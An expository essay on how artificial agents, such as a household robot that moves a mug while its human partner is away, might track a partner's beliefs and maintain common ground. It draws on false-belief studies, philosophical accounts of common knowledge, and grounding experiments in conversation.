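# Belief tracking and common ground when people and artificial agents work together in a shared space

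## The setting and the argument

People who work side by side rely on common ground, the information that they share and can each assume the other shares. Their work is situated when they act and talk in a physical or simulated environment that they both perceive and change. Researchers in robotics and language technology want artificial agents to join in this kind of work. Many hold that such an agent needs belief tracking, which means keeping a running estimate of what its partner believes, separate from what the agent itself believes.

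A person and a household robot are tidying up. A mug stands on the shelf, and both have seen it there. While the person is away answering the door, the robot puts the mug in the dishwasher and shuts it. The person comes back and, without looking at the shelf, says "I'll get the mug."

Suppose the robot stores only the state of the room, and its one entry for the mug reads "dishwasher". The robot matches the word "mug" to that object, takes the sentence to mean that the person will fetch the mug from the dishwasher, and finds nothing to correct. So it stays silent, or moves aside to clear the way to the dishwasher. The person then walks to the shelf, which the robot could not have predicted from its record.

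The robot could keep a second entry for where the person thinks the mug is and change it only after events that the person saw or heard about.

| Moment | Where the robot takes the mug to be | Where the robot takes the person to think it is |
|---|---|---|
| Both are in the kitchen | Shelf | Shelf |
| The robot moves the mug while the person is away | Dishwasher | Shelf |
| The person returns and says "I'll get the mug" | Dishwasher | Shelf |
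| The robot answers "It's in the dishwasher now" | Dishwasher | Dishwasher |

At the third step, the robot uses the right-hand column to predict where this person is about to go. It speaks because the two entries differ and the difference is relevant to what the person has just announced.

When the person returns, their beliefs depend on what they can see. A glance at the empty shelf would end their false belief but not tell them where the object is now, because a closed dishwasher hides its contents. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) includes the same contrast in a task where a person and a robot sort coloured cubes into two boxes. If the robot boxes a cube while the person is at another table, the person can later see where it went if the box is transparent, but if the box is opaque they know only that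 the cube has gone, not which box holds it.

An earlier example from the same group is even closer to the mug case. *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2023) describes a robot and a person cooking pasta together. While the person fetches the pasta from the next room, the robot may light the stove and salt the water. When the person returns, they will see that the stove is on, but they can't see the salt in the water and may well add more. The planning program predicts which of the person's beliefs will become false in a way that harms the task. The robot can then tell the person about the salt, or wait to add it until the person is there to watch.

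### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

The capacity that the second robot imitates got its name from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind", meaning that it attributes mental states to itself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe such states directly and because people can use inferences about them to predict behaviour. Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched short videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the same problem, in which a box weighed down by heavy cement blocks stood in the way.

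Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah had attributed to the actor a purpose and the knowledge of how to achieve it. They conceded that this experiment could not establish this, because Sarah might have completed a sequence familiar from her own life or picked what she would have done in the actor's place.

A false belief is a sharper test, because the facts and the other's belief then lead to different predictions. Wimmer and Perner published such a test in 1983. A child watches a story in which the protagonist puts an object in one location and leaves, and someone then moves it to another. The child must then point to where the protagonist will look. According to the abstract reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, none of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the original location in both of the stories they saw, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds.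 Forgetting explains little of this, because when 4- to 6-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the original location in only about a fifth of cases. The robot with a single record would fail as the youngest children did. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith simplified the test in 1985 for use with autistic children, and their story of Sally, whose marble Anne moves while Sally is out, became the standard version.

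Wimmer and Perner then continued their stories with the protagonist wanting either to tell a friend where the object was or to mislead a rival. Children who had correctly predicted the search also predicted, 85% of the time, that the protagonist would send the friend to the old location and the rival to the new one. They used a belief they knew was false to work out what the protagonist's intention would lead to. The robot has to do much the same with "I'll get the mug".

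According to the theory-of-mind entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children worldwide go from consistently wrong to consistently right answers to questions about false beliefs, typically in the preschool years. Researchers still disagree about whether infants understand false beliefs, and they doubt that apes do.

So far the robot has made only first-order attributions, estimating what the person believes about the mug. A second-order attribution is an estimate of what the person believes about someone's beliefs, such as the robot's. This can matter even in a kitchen, because a person who assumes that the robot also thinks the mug is on the shelf will take its silence as agreement. Premack and Woodruff set aside embedded cases such as "Mary knows that John thinks he will win" and remarked that about four levels are enough to make people uncomfortable. Perner and Wimmer studied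 the second level in children aged 5 to 10 in *John thinks that Mary thinks that…* (1985).

Roboticists have their own reasons to want the second level. Shekhar and colleagues moved to it because a person who leaves the room has expectations about what the robot will do in the meantime, and those expectations depend on what the person thinks the robot knows. *ToP-ToM* (2023) applies the second level to trust. The robot estimates how well its human partner thinks it is performing, and adjusts its behaviour when that opinion is undeservedly low.

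### Four premises

Bara, CH-Wang and Chai (2021), in *MINDCRAFT*, studied pairs of people building things together in the video game Minecraft. Each player had part of the plan, some of the tools and a first-person view of the scene. Bara and colleagues want agents that can infer a partner's beliefs during such a task, on the ground that theory of mind helps people to maintain common ground while beliefs "change on the fly". They do not set out their reasoning as a formal argument. Reconstructed from what they and similar researchers assume, it runs:

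1. Partners with different knowledge, skills and views need common ground to coordinate.
2. In a changing space, common ground goes out of date unless the partners maintain it.
3. Maintaining it requires representing the partner's beliefs separately from the facts.
4. Artificial agents can form and use such representations well enough to help.

Conclusion: agents that work with people should track their beliefs.

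The first premise, from the psychology of conversation, is that people need common ground to act together. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe two pianists who must play the same Mozart duet and match each other's entrances, loudness and tempo. They argue that the pianists cannot even begin without assuming a vast amount of shared information. The common-ground entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likewise calls joint activities impossible without the right common ground. Bara and colleagues add that the need should grow when partners are unequal, because a player who lacks both the full recipe and the right tools cannot finish alone and has to find out what the other knows and can do. Applying these claims about people to a person and a machine requires a further assumption, which is contested.

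The second premise also comes from Clark and Brennan, who hold that partners must update their common ground moment by moment. In conversation, partners do much of this updating through words, but in a kitchen the facts can change without anyone speaking. It was common ground that the mug was on the shelf, for example, but that belief became false when the robot lifted the mug.

Partners' beliefs can also diverge while both are in the room. In *Collaborative Effort towards Common Ground in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue* (2014), Chai, She and colleagues had people teach a robot the names of objects, some of which it could not recognise. When the robot only accepted or rejected what it heard, its partner could wrongly believe they had reached common ground. Neither side has a reason to start repairing a misunderstanding of this sort. In longer collaborations, according to *A Benchmark to Assess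 Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the misalignment accumulates and the human has to do all the repair.

The argument depends most on its third premise. The best support for this premise is the false-belief test. Wimmer and Perner held that understanding a wrong belief requires representing its wrongness in relation to one's own knowledge. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to machines in *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*. They distinguish a model of the physical world from a model of what people believe about it, and argue that a service robot needs the second to help a user who is wrong about where a cup is.

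But keeping common ground with Sally is a different task from predicting where she will look. A robot that told whoever walked in about every object it had moved would correct the person about the mug without estimating what the person thought. A robot that moved things only in the person's presence would rarely create the false belief. Premise 3 holds only if such habits fail or depend on belief estimates.

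It also refers to "the facts", but a robot has direct access only to its own record of them, which may be wrong. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, designed a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for this situation. If the robot refuses to open a drawer because its record lists the drawer as already open, the user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the system overwrites its record. A second entry for the partner's belief is therefore useful for correcting the robot as well as the partner, since a mismatch may mean that the robot should revise its own record.

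Premise 4 requires the agent to form good estimates and to act well on them. Favier and colleagues can meet the first requirement in their kitchen partly because they give the planner a model of the person's tasks and mark in advance which facts a person can see. In an ordinary home, the robot would have to judge for itself whether the person noticed the mug being moved, and it could mistakenly report something the person already knew or keep quiet when the person did not know. On the second requirement, *ToP-ToM* criticizes work on false beliefs in robots for focusing mostly on whether they pass the tests and leaving aside how such reasoning should enter their decisions.

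### A strong and a weak reading

Researchers differ widely in how strongly they state the conclusion. Favier and colleagues call it "essential" that a collaborative robot consider theory of mind, and *Functional advantages of an adaptive Theory of Mind for robotics* (2019), a review of robot designs, reports that understanding and tracking beliefs counts as "an essential requirement for successful human-robot interactions". Bara and colleagues write only that theory of mind plays an important role. The strong reading is that there is no common ground without belief tracking, while the weak reading is that belief tracking improves collaboration. Premise 3 belongs to the strong reading because it says "requires". The weak reading doesn't need that premise, but its defenders have to show that belief tracking improves collaboration enough to justify including it.

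The strong reading would be false if partners could keep their common ground through changes that one of them missed, even when the other stores no estimate of what that partner believes. The robot built by Besch and colleagues looks like such a case. When a user asks why it cannot grasp a greenish cup, the system finds that the robot knows of a green mug but does not currently see one, and explains this without a formal model of the user. The case is not decisive, because Besch and colleagues say that the robot implicitly estimates the user's model when it works out where the two models differ. The procedure also starts with a question, so the user must already have noticed that something is wrong. Similarly, a person in the kitchen who finds the shelf empty can ask where the mug is, and a robot with a single record can answer. A defender of the strong reading will point to the person who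 takes a different mug and never asks, or who salts the water twice. But the defender should not count every successful repair as disguised belief tracking, because then no evidence could count against the claim.

Evidence for belief tracking needs the same care, because an agent can say the right thing for the wrong reason. In *Unconfounding Common Ground*, Keysar proposed that experiments in this area should hold the information constant and vary only whether it is common. In the kitchen example, this means running two trials in which the mug is in the dishwasher and the person says the same words, but the person saw the mug being moved only in the first. A robot that mentions the dishwasher both times is only reporting the state of the room. Even a robot that mentions it only when the person missed the move might be following a cruder rule, such as "mention whatever changed while the person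 was out". A third trial, in which the person was out but has since heard about the mug from someone else, would reveal this, because a robot following that rule would still mention the dishwasher.

A fair comparison that showed no gain from belief tracking would be strong evidence against the weak reading. The same agent would work with people with its belief tracking switched on and then off, and the experimenters would measure time, errors and how much explaining the people had to do. With tracking off, the agent should follow a sensible, simple policy, such as announcing every change, because almost anything beats a robot that never speaks. Favier and colleagues expect tracking to do better than such a policy because they consider redundant communication annoying and wasteful. A null result would tell us little if both partners saw everything all the time, since the two entries for the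 mug would never differ. If tracking fails to help in a task with real absences, the agent's estimates may be poor, which is a problem for premise 4, or they may be correct but make no difference to the work. Experimenters could separate the two by giving the agent the person's true beliefs and seeing whether the collaboration improves.

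## What common ground is

Two people can have the same information without it being common ground between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives an example. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then separately emails Barney the same message. Both men now know, but neither has any reason to think that the other does. If she had sent one email to both men, her visit would have been common ground. Philosophers disagree about what the joint email adds, and their answers lead to very different estimates of how much a robot would have to store about its partner's beliefs.

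### Mutual and common knowledge

Let p be a proposition, such as "the mug is in the dishwasher", and let E(p) mean that everyone in a group knows p. If E(p) is true, p is mutual knowledge. This leaves open what anyone knows about anyone else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives for class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. If one of them then says so aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows, which is E(E(p)). Everyone knows that too, and so on without end. Common knowledge, C(p), is the whole series:

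C(p) = E(p) and E(E(p)) and E(E(E(p))) and …

The series goes back to the philosophers David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), and Stephen Schiffer, in *Meaning* (1972), though Schiffer called it "mutual knowledge".

Telling people something they all already know can change what they can work out. Halpern and Moses (1990) illustrate this in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* with a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads. Alice and Bob are both muddy, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father asks repeatedly whether either can prove that they are muddy. If he says nothing else, they will always answer "no". Each knows that at least one child is muddy, but Alice thinks she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she does not know that Bob knows this. If the father first announces that at least one of them is muddy, both still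 answer "no" to his first question, but Alice can then reason that if she were clean, Bob would have said "yes". Bob can reason the same way, so both answer "yes" the second time. With two muddy children, the solution requires two levels of the series, meaning that everyone knows that everyone knows at least one child is muddy. With k muddy children, it requires k levels.

These definitions need adjusting for conversation because common ground can be false, and nobody can know something false. After the robot has moved the mug, for example, the person still relies on its being on the shelf as common ground. Theorists of conversation therefore tend to replace "knows" with "believes" or the looser "has information that", and keep the levels.

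The person's reliance also shows that actual common ground can differ from what one partner believes it to be. In *Common ground*, a chapter of *Using Language*, Herbert Clark (1996) imagines examining a shell on the beach with his son. The father assumes they both take it for a snail shell, while the son assumes they both take it for a conch. They discover the mistake only when the father later mentions "the snail shell" and his son asks which snail shell he means. Only an omniscient observer could state what is really common ground between them. Each partner has to act on his own belief about it, and so does a robot.

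### What partners accept

In Robert Stalnaker's 1978 account of assertion, speakers' common ground is the set of "possible worlds", or ways the world might be, that fit what they jointly take for granted. An assertion proposes adding something to what they take for granted, which would remove some worlds from the set. If Betty and Barney agree that today will be dry but have not settled whether it will be warm enough to swim, their set contains warm dry worlds and cold dry ones. When Betty reports a forecast of 24°C and Barney accepts it, the cold ones are removed.

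Speakers need only accept what is in the common ground, which means treating it as true for the purposes of the conversation. Stalnaker held that people normally believe what they accept, but can accept something without believing it. A person and a robot laying the table might both accept that six guests are coming although each expects four. If the robot consulted only its estimate of what the person believes, it would put out too few plates, so it needs a record of what the two have agreed to assume.

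The simplest version of this account does not handle changes in the kitchen well. When the person says "I'll get the mug", the mug is on the shelf in every world in what they take to be the common ground. If the reply "It's in the dishwasher now" only removed the worlds where the mug is not in the dishwasher, no worlds would remain, so the partners first have to give up something they had accepted.

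A more basic objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on common ground points out, is that two people who merely happen to have the same information can have the same set of worlds, so the set alone cannot distinguish Betty's joint email from her separate ones. Stalnaker later defined common ground as what all accept, all accept that all accept, and so on, which reintroduces the levels. Some theorists instead define common ground by speakers' commitments to each other, but those who define it by mental states have to say how many levels they need.

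### The film at the Roxy

Clark and Marshall (1981), in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, argued that no finite number of levels is enough, even for a phrase as ordinary as "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight". In their story, Ann asks Bob, "Have you ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight?", meaning the Marx Brothers film *Monkey Business*. Ann's knowing which film is on is not enough for Bob to understand her. In each version below, she and Bob have read the early edition of the newspaper together. It lists *A Day at the Races*, which the late edition corrects to *Monkey Business*.

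| Version | What happens before Ann asks | What Ann cannot count on |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ann alone sees the correction | That Bob knows the right film |
| 3 | Bob circles the correction; Ann later sees his circle, but he does not know that she has | That Bob knows that she knows |
| 4 | Ann marks the correction and secretly watches Bob find her mark | That Bob knows that she knows that he knows |
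| 5 | Bob circles the correction and sees Ann notice his circle; she sees him watching in a mirror, but he does not realise it | That Bob knows that she knows that he knows that she knows |

In version 3, Bob has good reason to think Ann still believes the early edition, so he will probably take her to mean *A Day at the Races*. Version 4 is less clear. Bob realises that Ann has seen the correction, but he thinks she doesn't know that he has seen it too. He may conclude that she expects him to think of *A Day at the Races*. If he didn't reason that far, he would just answer about *Monkey Business*, since both of them know it is on. Clark and Marshall need only the weaker claim that Ann could not be confident he would take her to mean *Monkey Business*.

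A case like version 4 could arise in the kitchen if the person glimpses the robot through the doorway as it puts the mug in the dishwasher. The robot's camera records the person watching, but the person does not realise this. The robot's two entries for the mug now agree, so when the person says "I'll get the mug", the robot says nothing. The person assumes that the robot thinks they are mistaken, so they may wonder why it did not correct them. The robot's first-order estimate was right, but to foresee the misunderstanding it would have needed a third-order estimate of what the person thinks the robot thinks the person believes.

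Clark and Marshall could continue the series because, whatever Bob must know for the reference to succeed, they could describe a situation in which Ann is not sure that he knows it. They derived a paradox from four assumptions:

1. Ann tries to refer to things in ways that Bob will not misunderstand.
2. To do this, she must assure herself of every condition in the infinite series.
3. Checking each condition takes some time.
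4. She produces the phrase within a few seconds.

The last two assumptions seemed to them almost impossible to give up, which left the first two.

### A shared basis

Under a weaker version of the first assumption, Ann checks a few levels and accepts an occasional misunderstanding. If the first four conditions hold, the rest very probably do too, and Bob can always ask which film she means. Other theorists have built such a limit into the definition itself. Bach and Harnish, for example, stopped at three levels.

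Clark and Marshall thought that people sometimes reason this way but doubted that they usually do, because nested statements are hard to keep in mind, especially beyond the fourth level. They also cited a study in which no more than half of twelve-year-olds could handle even the simplest reciprocal thoughts in cartoons, although children of six to eight mostly use definite phrases appropriately. They admitted that this evidence was far from conclusive, because the children in the study had to talk explicitly about thoughts.

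Their main argument concerned the evidence Ann would use to infer each condition, since she has no list of what Bob knows about what she knows. The best evidence for the third condition would be that she and Bob had looked at the correction together. That event is equally good evidence for the fourth condition and all the others, so she has no reason to go through them one at a time.

Lewis had already worked out the logic of this reply. A proposition p is common ground in a group if there is some basis b that meets three conditions:

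1. Everyone in the group has information that b holds.
2. b indicates to everyone that everyone has information that b holds.
3. b indicates to everyone that p.

Let b be the scene in which the person and the robot both look at the mug on the shelf and each sees the other looking. By the first and third conditions, the person has reason to believe that the mug is there. By the second, the person has reason to believe that the robot is aware of the same scene. If the robot draws the same conclusions from the scene, the person also has reason to believe that the robot has reason to believe that the mug is there. The robot can reason the same way about the person, each can take into account that the other can do so, and every further level follows. Lewis, quoted by Clark, called this "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning".

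Lewis's levels of common ground are reasons to believe rather than beliefs, so his account avoids the objection that each partner would need infinitely many beliefs. People can have reasons that they never use, and they may form actual beliefs for only the first few levels. Schiffer answered the same objection by saying that most of this knowledge is implicit, in the way that an Oxford don knows that his grandmother was not married to Mussolini without ever having considered it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on common ground rejects the comparison, because the don would agree at once if asked, whereas nobody would readily agree to the seventy-sixth level of "we know that we know".

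Clark and Marshall's copresence heuristics are ways of recognising a suitable basis for common ground. Physical copresence, in which the partners and the object are openly together, gives the strongest evidence. Other bases give weaker evidence, so the partners have to assume more.

| Basis | Example in the kitchen | What the robot has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Physical copresence now | Both are looking at the mug | The person is attending at the same time and reasons normally |
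| Physical copresence earlier | They looked at it together this morning | The same, and the person remembers it |
| Linguistic copresence | The robot has just mentioned a mug | The person was attending, remembers and understood |
| Community membership | Everyone in the household knows where the mugs belong | Each takes the other to belong to the household, and all its members know this |

Partners often combine these sources of common ground. Someone who has just heard a dishwasher mentioned can immediately understand "the door", because it is common ground in the wider community that dishwashers have doors.

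Clark and Marshall pointed to indirect evidence that people use such heuristics. The main kinds of definite reference match the kinds of basis for common ground. Speakers use "that mug" with a gesture for something physically present, "it" for something already mentioned, and proper names for things a community knows. The match suggests that the type of basis affects speakers' choice of words, but it does not show what they compute as they speak. In *Common ground*, a review of the linguistic and psychological research, Rubio-Fernandez and Harris (2026) argue that people have several mechanisms for managing background information and that the situation affects which are available and efficient. If so, people could rely on copresence most of the time and still check a few levels when something seems wrong.

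### Messages that may not arrive

Partners who are apart cannot look at the same scene together, and sending messages is a poor substitute. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. Neither will attack without being sure that the other will, and they can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

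General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A does not know this, so B sends an acknowledgement. B then cannot be sure that the acknowledgement has arrived, so A has to acknowledge it. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge about the plan, but the general who sent the last one is always unsure whether it arrived.

Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough to guarantee that the generals attack together. Suppose some number were enough, and take the smallest. It cannot be zero, because B would then never hear of the plan. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it has arrived. Since the generals attack only together, the other must attack even if the message is lost. One fewer message would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the assumption that this was the smallest number. Halpern and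 Moses also prove that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack, and that when delivery is not guaranteed, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been so without them. Some facts can become common knowledge without messages. For example, if everyone can see the same clock, at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five.

Halpern and Moses's definition of knowledge makes it possible to apply the result to a robot without deciding whether it has a mind. A processor knows p if p is true in every situation that it cannot tell apart from the actual one. Suppose the robot moves the mug while the person is out and sends a message about it to their phone. There are three possible situations:

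- A: the robot has moved the mug, and the person has read the message.
- B: the robot has moved the mug, but the message was lost.
- C: the mug is still on the shelf, and the robot has sent nothing.

The robot cannot tell A from B, and a person who has received nothing cannot tell B from C. If A is the actual situation, both know that the mug is in the dishwasher, so E(p) holds. But the robot cannot rule out B, in which the person does not know this, so E(E(p)) fails, and so does common knowledge. If the person replies "OK" and the reply arrives, E(E(p)) holds, but now the person cannot be sure that the robot received the reply.

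People would still say that the robot has told the person about the mug. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) proposed a less strict standard, common p-belief, where p is a probability, not a proposition. Everyone must believe the claim with probability at least p, believe with probability at least p that everyone does so, and so on. As with Lewis's basis, a single event can establish all these levels of belief, provided that whenever it occurs, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has occurred and believes the claim with at least that probability.

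Suppose the person reads 95% of the robot's messages, and take situation A as the event. When A occurs, the person is certain of it because they have read the message, and the robot gives it a probability of 0.95. Both are certain that the mug is in the dishwasher. So the mug's new location is common 0.95-belief after a single message, without any acknowledgement.

The generals could do the same if they stopped demanding certainty. A would send one message and attack, and B would attack on receiving it. If the messenger gets through 95% of the time, A will attack alone one time in twenty. That failure rate may be too high for an attack, but it is probably acceptable when a robot tells someone it has moved a mug. The threshold can depend on how much harm a failure would do, so the robot could ask for an acknowledgement before it relies on a message about a hot stove, but not when the message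 is about a mug.

### How much a robot would have to store

The definitions make very different demands on a robot that has one partner and wants to keep track of one fact.

| Account | What the robot stores | Highest order of belief attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual knowledge | Its own entry and an entry for the person's belief | First |
| Common knowledge, level by level | An endless list | No limit |
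| The same list, cut off after four levels | Four statements | Third |
| Stalnaker's set of worlds | One entry among the things both accept | None |
| Shared basis | One entry marked "common", with its basis | None while the basis holds |
| Common p-belief | One entry marked "common", with its basis and a probability | None while the basis holds |

Four statements are enough for the shortened list because the robot needs only its own beliefs, from "the mug is on the shelf" to "the person thinks that I think that they think it is on the shelf". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry counts 30 statements for two partners and four levels because it includes both partners' beliefs and what each thinks about their own beliefs. The total rises to 120 with three partners and 340 with four.

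Even full common knowledge does not require infinite storage. Halpern and Moses define a processor's knowledge as whatever follows from its view of the situation, whether or not the processor has computed it. A robot could store a single entry marked "common" and derive any level from it when needed. The levels are all equivalent when several processors share one memory and know only what is in it, because whatever one of them knows is then common knowledge among them. Two robots that work entirely from the same database would therefore not need to track each other's beliefs. But a person cannot work directly from the robot's database, and the robot has no access to the person's memory.

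A single entry is enough only as long as its basis holds for both partners. In the mug example, the basis was that the person and the robot had looked at the mug on the shelf together. After the robot moves the mug, having looked at it together still indicates to the person that the mug is on the shelf, but no longer indicates this to the robot. Lewis's third condition now fails for the robot, and the person has no way of noticing.

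The robot's old entry is now false, but replacing it with only "dishwasher" is not enough. The robot also needs an entry like "The person believes it is common ground that the mug is on the shelf." Clark gives the same structure for a lie. To get his son to a surprise party, a father tells him that the neighbours have a new dog. The father has to represent both what his son believes to be common ground and the fact that there is no dog.

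This single nested entry implies that the person thinks the mug is on the shelf and thinks the robot believes this too. The robot can therefore predict that the person will go to the shelf and will take the robot's silence as agreement, without storing a separate second-order belief. More complicated failures require more nesting. For example, if the person secretly saw the robot move the mug, and the robot noticed them watching, this entry is wrong and the robot needs a longer one.

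Partners can also agree by luck. Clark describes a father and son who both believe it is common ground that the father will be home at six. Each believes this because of a note he left for the other, but neither has read the other's note. Their beliefs match, so comparing them would reveal nothing wrong. If the father then changes his plans and leaves a message saying "an hour later than I said in my note", the son will not know which note he means. A robot that recorded what a person believed but not why could make the same mistake.

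The robot could instead say "I've put the mug in the dishwasher" as soon as the person comes in. This would create a new, linguistic basis for common ground, and the robot could go back to a single entry marked "common". But even a robot that announced every change would be assuming that the person was listening and had understood.

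## How partners build and maintain common ground

People who work together usually look for evidence that a partner has listened and understood, and they give such evidence when a partner is talking to them. Psychologists call this process grounding, and Clark and Brennan hold that partners cannot properly update their common ground without it. Experiments on pairs of people can therefore test premise 2, that common ground in a changing space goes out of date unless the partners maintain it. These experiments also bear on premise 3, because a person might keep up with a partner by estimating what the partner believes, or just by reacting to what the partner visibly does.

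### Presentation, evidence and acceptance

Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to discourse*, divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, a speaker offers an utterance to a partner. In the acceptance phase, the partner gives evidence of understanding it, and the speaker treats that evidence as good enough. If the evidence reveals a problem, they repair it before going on. Clark and Schaefer claim that this pattern accounts for most of the successful talk in the London-Lund corpus, a large collection of everyday conversations.

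Suppose Priya and Tom are cooking with two pans on the stove.

| Move | What happens | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Priya asks Tom to put the lid on the small pan | Offers an instruction that Tom may or may not understand |
| Evidence of a problem | Tom asks whether she means the one with the milk | Shows that he heard the words but is unsure which pan she means |
| Repair | Priya tells him that she means the rice | Replaces the description that failed |
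| Evidence of understanding | Tom holds the lid over the rice | Lets Priya see which pan he has in mind |
| Acceptance | Priya asks him to turn the heat down too | Shows, by going on, that she is satisfied |

*Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (Clark and Krych, 2004) sets out, in order, four levels at which Tom could have gone wrong. He has to notice that Priya is speaking, identify her words, understand what she means by them and consider doing what she asks. Success at a higher level is evidence of success at the lower ones, so when Tom holds the lid over the rice, Priya doesn't need to ask whether he heard her.

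Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, argue that a listener usually accepts what a speaker has said by letting the conversation continue, because both partners recognise that the listener could have objected. They add that this signal can mislead, since the listener may have misunderstood without realising it or may be pretending to have understood.

Partners stop looking for evidence of understanding when they reach the grounding criterion, the mutual belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. People in conversation settle for less certainty than the two generals wanted, and how much less depends on the purpose. Someone dictating a telephone number tends to give a few digits at a time and wait for the listener to confirm each group, because one wrong digit makes the number useless.

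The criterion mentions a mutual belief, but this does not settle premise 3, because the criterion describes the state the partners are trying to reach, and they might reach it by a simpler procedure. Priya could look at where Tom is holding the lid, carry on if it is over the right pan, and object if it is not. She would be comparing the lid's position with what she wanted, and would not need to store anything about Tom's beliefs.

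### Sharing the work

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that partners try to minimise the total work both do from presentation to acceptance, a principle called least collaborative effort. Speakers could avoid many repairs by planning each description more carefully, but it often takes less joint work to offer a rough one and let the listener help. In one conversation that Wilkes-Gibbs recorded, a speaker got as far as "That tree has, uh, uh" and the listener supplied "tentworms". Speakers also use "what's-his-name" as a placeholder until they remember the name, or say a name with rising intonation to check that the listener recognises it.

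The easiest way to establish common ground depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight features that a medium may have, such as whether the partners are in the same place, whether each receives a message as soon as the other produces it, and whether they can revise a message before sending it. When a medium lacks one of these features, some kinds of evidence are harder to provide. Over the telephone, Tom can't show Priya which pan he means, so he has to describe it. If they were writing letters, each could revise the wording first, but a misunderstanding might last until the next letter arrived. When partners lose an easy source of evidence, they will probably put more effort into another source or accept more mistakes.

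### Agreeing on what to call things

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs studied how partners divide this work when they have no ready-made names for what they are discussing. Students worked in pairs, separated by an opaque screen. Each had cards showing the same 12 tangrams, abstract silhouettes made from simple geometric pieces. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put theirs in the same order. Each pair did this six times.

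Directors used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about 8 in the sixth. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms sticking out in front, and ended with "the ice skater". Matchers helped shape the descriptions. For instance, when one director described a figure as a man holding a book, the matcher asked whether he was "kind of standing up", and the director agreed.

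Practice alone could make directors briefer, so the fall in words does not show that they were tracking what a particular partner knew. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, tested whether they were by giving directors a second matcher. Directors kept using short references with newcomers who had been silent participants in the first conversation. Their references became less efficient with other newcomers, even those who had heard that conversation and seen the figures. This is close to the comparison Keysar wanted, because these last newcomers had much the same information as the silent participants but had not received it as participants.

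Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark concluded that partners develop beliefs about what they share. Horton and Gerrig, in *The impact of memory demands on audience design during language production*, offer a simpler explanation, in which speakers fit their words to a partner largely through ordinary memory, with no special representation of common ground. A familiar matcher might remind the director of "the ice skater" because the director has used the phrase with that person before. Someone who had only listened in might remind the director of it less strongly. The effect of changing the matcher therefore shows that directors responded to their history with a partner, but not whether they also estimated what the partner believed.

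Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark (1996) used the term "conceptual pact" for an agreement about how to describe something. In their experiments, pairs who had to tell one shoe from several others settled on specific terms such as "the loafer". When the same shoe later appeared among other kinds of object, "the shoe" would have been enough, but speakers often kept to "the loafer". They were more likely to go back to "the shoe" with a new partner. Speakers who kept to the specific term may have been honouring an agreement, but habit could have a similar effect. *Speakers' experiences and audience design* argues that speakers must notice that an adjustment is needed and often overcome tendencies to be consistent and brief.

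A robot could copy much of this behaviour by storing, for each partner, the last description that worked. This record would stay useful when objects moved. If someone moves a shoe from the door to under the bed, "the loafer" still identifies it, but the shared assumption that it is by the door becomes false. The tangram task is therefore better evidence of how partners build common ground than of how they keep it up to date.

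### Building with and without a view

Clark and Krych used a task in which the objects changed at every step. A director had a model made of six to eight large Lego blocks and told a builder how to copy it. Each pair did this for ten models. In 14 pairs, the director could see the builder's work area, and in another 14, a low barrier hid it. Ten more directors recorded their instructions for builders who listened later and could pause or rewind the tape.

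| Condition | Average time per model | Models with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Partners talk, work area visible | 90 seconds | 5 of 140 |
| Partners talk, work area hidden | 194 seconds | 7 of 140 |
| Builder follows a recording | 245 seconds, after the director had spent 274 | 39 of 100 |

Hiding the work area more than doubled the time but hardly affected accuracy. The partners made up for the missing view by talking, using 450 words per model instead of 213. Much of the extra talk was checking. On one model that Clark and Krych timed, pairs with a hidden work area spent 21% of their time confirming that correctly placed blocks were correct, compared with 5% for the other pairs. Seeing each other's faces made no measurable difference.

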